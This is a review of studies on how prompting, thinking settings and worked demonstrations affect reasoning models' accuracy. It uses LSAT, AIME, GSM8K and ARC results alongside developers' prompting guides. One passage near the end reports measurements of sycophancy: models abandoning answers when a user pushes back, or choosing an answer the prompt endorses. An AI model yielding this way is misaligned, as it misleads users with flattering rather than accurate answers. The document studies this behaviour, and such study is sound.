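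Gemini 2.0 Flash's average accuracy rose with step-by-step prompting, but the number of questions it always got right fell. An invented example, in which a model answers ten questions 25 times each, shows how this can happen. With direct prompting, the model always gets five right and gets each of the others right 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. With step-by-step prompting, it gets each of the first five right 96% of the time and each of the others 50% of the time, which raises the average to 73%. But the chance of getting one of the first five right all 25 times is 0.96²⁵, or 36%, so the share of questions it always gets right falls from 50% to about 18%.

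When a model writes out its steps, each run has many more points where it can diverge, so an occasional error on an easy question is unsurprising. Someone who asks once should care about average accuracy, while a company that runs the same check thousands of times may care more about the rare failures.

Some of the gain in the ordinary models also comes from "Think step by step" restoring reasoning steps that the direct prompt suppresses. When the researchers removed both the instruction and the required answer format in a third condition, many models wrote short chains of thought anyway.

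Asking for steps made ordinary models 35–600% slower, adding about 5 to 15 seconds per request. Reasoning models became 20–80% slower, which added 10 to 20 seconds because they were slower to begin with. Average accuracy rose by about 3 points for two of the three reasoning models and fell for the third.

### Three prompts for a law-school test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested the effect of the prompt and, separately, the value of the model's reasoning. The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, has multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension.

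Ku gave eight reasoning models the same questions with three different prompts. The minimal prompt asked only for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to act as an expert instructor, identify the premises and conclusion, and then eliminate each wrong option with explicit reasons. The third prompt allowed only the letter of the answer. For the two models whose settings allowed it, Ku also switched off the thinking phase, in which a model writes out its working before it replies. The table gives accuracy on 1,037 questions from older tests.

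| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | – |
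| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | – |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. The "letter only" column would have been the most surprising in 2022, when asking for an immediate answer could remove most of a model's ability to solve multi-step problems. Here the restriction applied only to the visible reply, which the models wrote after they had done their reasoning.

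GPT-5 missed only about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the minimal prompt, so no other prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 points. A bad prompt could have lowered the score a lot, but none did. However, a mild disturbance may do no harm when the questions are this easy for the model. The two small models' scores could easily have risen or fallen, and their averages also stayed within 1.5 points. But their answers were much noisier, and Ku could not show that their scores under the three prompts were equivalent to within 2 points.

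The smaller and newer of Ku's two question sets has 77 questions from April 2025, after every model's training data ended. On these, the 8B model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% when restricted to a letter, a statistically significant gap of 13 questions. The gap disappeared on the larger set, which shows how easily noise can be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logical reasoning with the structured prompt than with the other two (p = 0.009), which was the only hint that prescribing a method can hurt performance. But with eight models and two kinds of question, there was about a 13% chance of at least one result that strong if the prompts made no difference.

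### Switching the thinking off

Removing the thinking phase had a clearer effect than changing the prompt. GPT-5 lost 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5, while each model's score had varied by only 0.2 points across the three prompts. Because scores were so high, these losses more than doubled the number of errors, from about 12 to 47 for GPT-5 and from about 22 to 48 for Claude. On the 77 newer questions, GPT-5 lost 5.2 points and Claude lost 7.8, but only Claude's loss was significant.

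Claude's accuracy fell by 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary models, with large gains on symbolic problems and little elsewhere. GPT-5 fits this pattern less well, since it lost 3.8 points in one section and 2.7 in the other.

The test probably understates the value of written steps. It seems to have used the minimal prompt, which did not forbid writing out steps in the visible reply, so a model could still have reasoned there with its thinking phase off. Using the letter-only prompt with thinking switched off would come closer to a direct answer.

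A thinking phase was not enough for a high score either. The two small models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and wrote in the same style, but scored more than 30 points below it.

### Demonstrations of good reasoning

Worked examples raised accuracy by tens of points in 2022, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports, among R1's limitations, that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples.

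One possible reason is that the usual demonstrations are too crude. People wrote them for weaker models, and a few lines of arithmetic may be a poor template for a model that can reason for pages. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this using long, high-quality solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations. For each question, a search tool picked the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000.

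Adding demonstrations to the prompt lowered accuracy in all five models on both tests. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and by 4 to 8 with three. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

Two of the models had been trained on R1's reasoning, so the style of the demonstrations was similar to their training data. If the models simply imitated demonstrations, this similarity should have helped. The demonstrations were also long, and a control with equally long but irrelevant text would show how much of the loss came from length alone.

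Wang, Liang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the model copies from a problem that only looks similar. Their example is less convincing than it seems. The demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. This is correct, although the researchers treat it as a mistake carried over from the demonstration. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and since they total 36, both must be 18. If the model made a mistake, it was elsewhere, perhaps in not requiring the last digit to be even.

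Their second explanation is that the model fails to adapt a useful method, and their example of this is sound. The demonstration lists every pair of neighbours to rule out adjacent choices. In the new problem, people choose chairs in a row, and no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides. That rules out choosing three adjacent chairs but allows two. The model applied the demonstration's rule and ruled out two as well.

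Removing the demonstration after the model had finished reasoning improved accuracy, but generally not to the level without any demonstration. A longer procedure did better. The model compared the two problems, wrote down which strategies might carry over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025 and o1-mini's by 2.7 points. Demonstrations can therefore contain information that a strong model can use, even when placing them directly before the question lowers accuracy. Part of the gain may also come from the extra stages, which gave the model more chances to think.

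These losses are compatible with the large gains from demonstrations of base-9 addition, which supplied a rule that the models mostly could not apply without help. A reasoning model has usually already learned the mathematics that a competition problem requires, so a solution to another problem helps less and can still mislead it.

### Replies that run out of room

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared seven open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. They used a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for steps, and a prompt that gave demonstrations with steps. The table gives accuracy for two of the Gemma models on 238 questions from each maths set. The MATH questions come from that set's three easiest levels.

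| Model and test | Plain | Request for steps | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, GSM8K | 79.4% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B, MATH | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MATH | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |

Demonstrations lowered the larger model's accuracy by 11 to 12 points on both tests, but raised the smaller model's by 6 points on MATH. The highest GSM8K score of any model, 81.9%, came from Qwen3 8B with demonstrations. So the advice to avoid demonstrations does not hold for every open model.

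These figures are hard to interpret because replies were limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH, whereas DeepSeek allowed more than 32,000 when it trained R1-Zero. This limit probably explains why models from 2025 and 2026 scored below the 85.4% that Llama 3.1 8B reached on GSM8K in Sprague and colleagues' tests. Some of the apparent effect of demonstrations may also come from their effect on reply length.

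The clearest case is Phi-4-Reasoning, which scored between 0.8% and 4.2% on GSM8K. At least 95% of its replies contained no answer that the software could extract. Manik and Wang describe this as a failure to follow the required interface. But the replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, so most must have been close to the token limit when they stopped, and the model was probably still working on the problem. A more lenient search of the same replies found the right answer in 45–51% of them.

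The wording of the answer format also had a large effect. On ARC-Challenge, the original "chain-of-thought" prompt allowed only an answer. Manik and Wang tried a version that permitted up to four short steps and required the letter on a marked final line. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. When a second extraction rule was applied to the same replies, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.0%. Much of the first gain therefore depended on how the software extracted the answer, although the prompt change still added 19 points under the second rule.

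They also found and corrected an error that would have reversed one conclusion. In their version of TruthfulQA, the right answer was option A for all 500 questions, and Phi-4-Reasoning had scored 100% with demonstrations. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the extraction rule, it scored 0.6%, while always choosing A would have scored 23.8%. Neither score is much evidence of what the model knows.

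### What developers advise

Developers' guides have changed along with the models. OpenAI's 2025 guide *Reasoning best practices*, for models such as o3 and o4-mini, tells users to leave out "think step by step", which it says may not help and can sometimes hinder. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first, and being very specific about the goal and any constraints. Anthropic's tips from the same year for Claude's thinking mode advise starting with general instructions and adding detailed steps only if something goes wrong. They still recommend chain-of-thought prompting when thinking is switched off.

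Later guides give the same advice for longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model decide how to reach it. It also suggests retesting low and medium effort, a setting outside the prompt that controls how much the model reasons, before choosing a higher one. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) dates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide to 9 July 2026 and reports that in OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner standing instructions raised scores by 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. Leaner prompts may also contain fewer contradictions, so these figures cannot show whether length itself was the problem.

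OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, hardly discusses how to make a model reason. Most of its advice for GPT-6 Astra concerns what the user wants: how far to proceed without asking, how much to test code, and how to format the reply. It also warns that the model can be more sensitive to instructions elsewhere in its context and may stop early if guidance in a file is unclear or conflicting. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, puts guidance for individual models before its general techniques. That order makes sense because prompts that suit one model have often failed on another.

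The table sets the main pieces of advice beside the nearest measurement.

| Advice | Models it was written for | Nearest measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out "think step by step" | OpenAI's o-series | Adding it changed average accuracy by −3.3 to +3.1 points and took 20–80% longer |
| Try without demonstrations first | DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o-series | One demonstration cost 6–16 points on AIME 2025 in models of up to 32 billion parameters |
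| Describe the outcome, not the procedure | GPT-5.5 | A prescribed method changed the larger models' LSAT scores by less than 1 point |
| Specify the output format | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-6 | Allowing steps and a marked final line raised ARC-Challenge scores by 31 points in four open models |
| Compare effort settings | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 | Switching thinking off cost 2.5–3.4 points on the LSAT |

The advice about the trigger phrase is right about cost but overstates the harm to accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose slightly for OpenAI's own o3-mini and o4-mini. The advice to describe outcomes has the weakest support here, because an exam question already specifies the outcome and the prescribed method was sensible. That finding may not apply to a coding agent with pages of standing instructions. Most of the measurements also come from 2025 models, while the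 newest guides are for models released in late 2026.

### What a prompt still changes

Prompts can still have large effects when they leave something unspecified. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) studied 132,000 prompt variants and found that specialist terms and explicit instructions were associated with more stable output. A tool that rewrote prompts this way reduced variation in performance on code generation by up to 40.7%. In their first report, Meincke and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models, did worse on GPQA Diamond without instructions for formatting the answer.

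How a user words their pushback also still affects reasoning models, at least small ones. *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026) tested how often models abandon an answer when a user disagrees. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, twelve alternative wordings of the pushback lowered that rate by an average of 29 points compared with the study's standard wording. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 23 questions qualified for the comparison, but two people wrote the wordings independently, and both sets lowered the rate.

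*AfriSyCo* (2026) found an even larger change in a test of whether models go along with an answer that the prompt endorses. Qwen3 8B chose the endorsed answer for 34 of 48 items with one wording in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and for 2 with a paraphrase. Rewording may change how confident or insistent the speaker sounds. That doesn't change the answer to a maths problem, but in a test like this it could reasonably affect the model's response, so it may explain part of the difference.

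The content of a question can also still reduce a reasoning model's accuracy. Irrelevant details lowered o1-preview's accuracy on word problems, and the model decoded ciphers less accurately when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. Because these changes affect the problem or its answer, a better instruction may not prevent the errors.

The effort setting now does much of what the trigger phrase once did. A test score reported without it is incomplete, just as an older score was without the prompt. For some models, the original experiment is no longer possible. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so researchers can compare different amounts of reasoning but cannot test either model without it.
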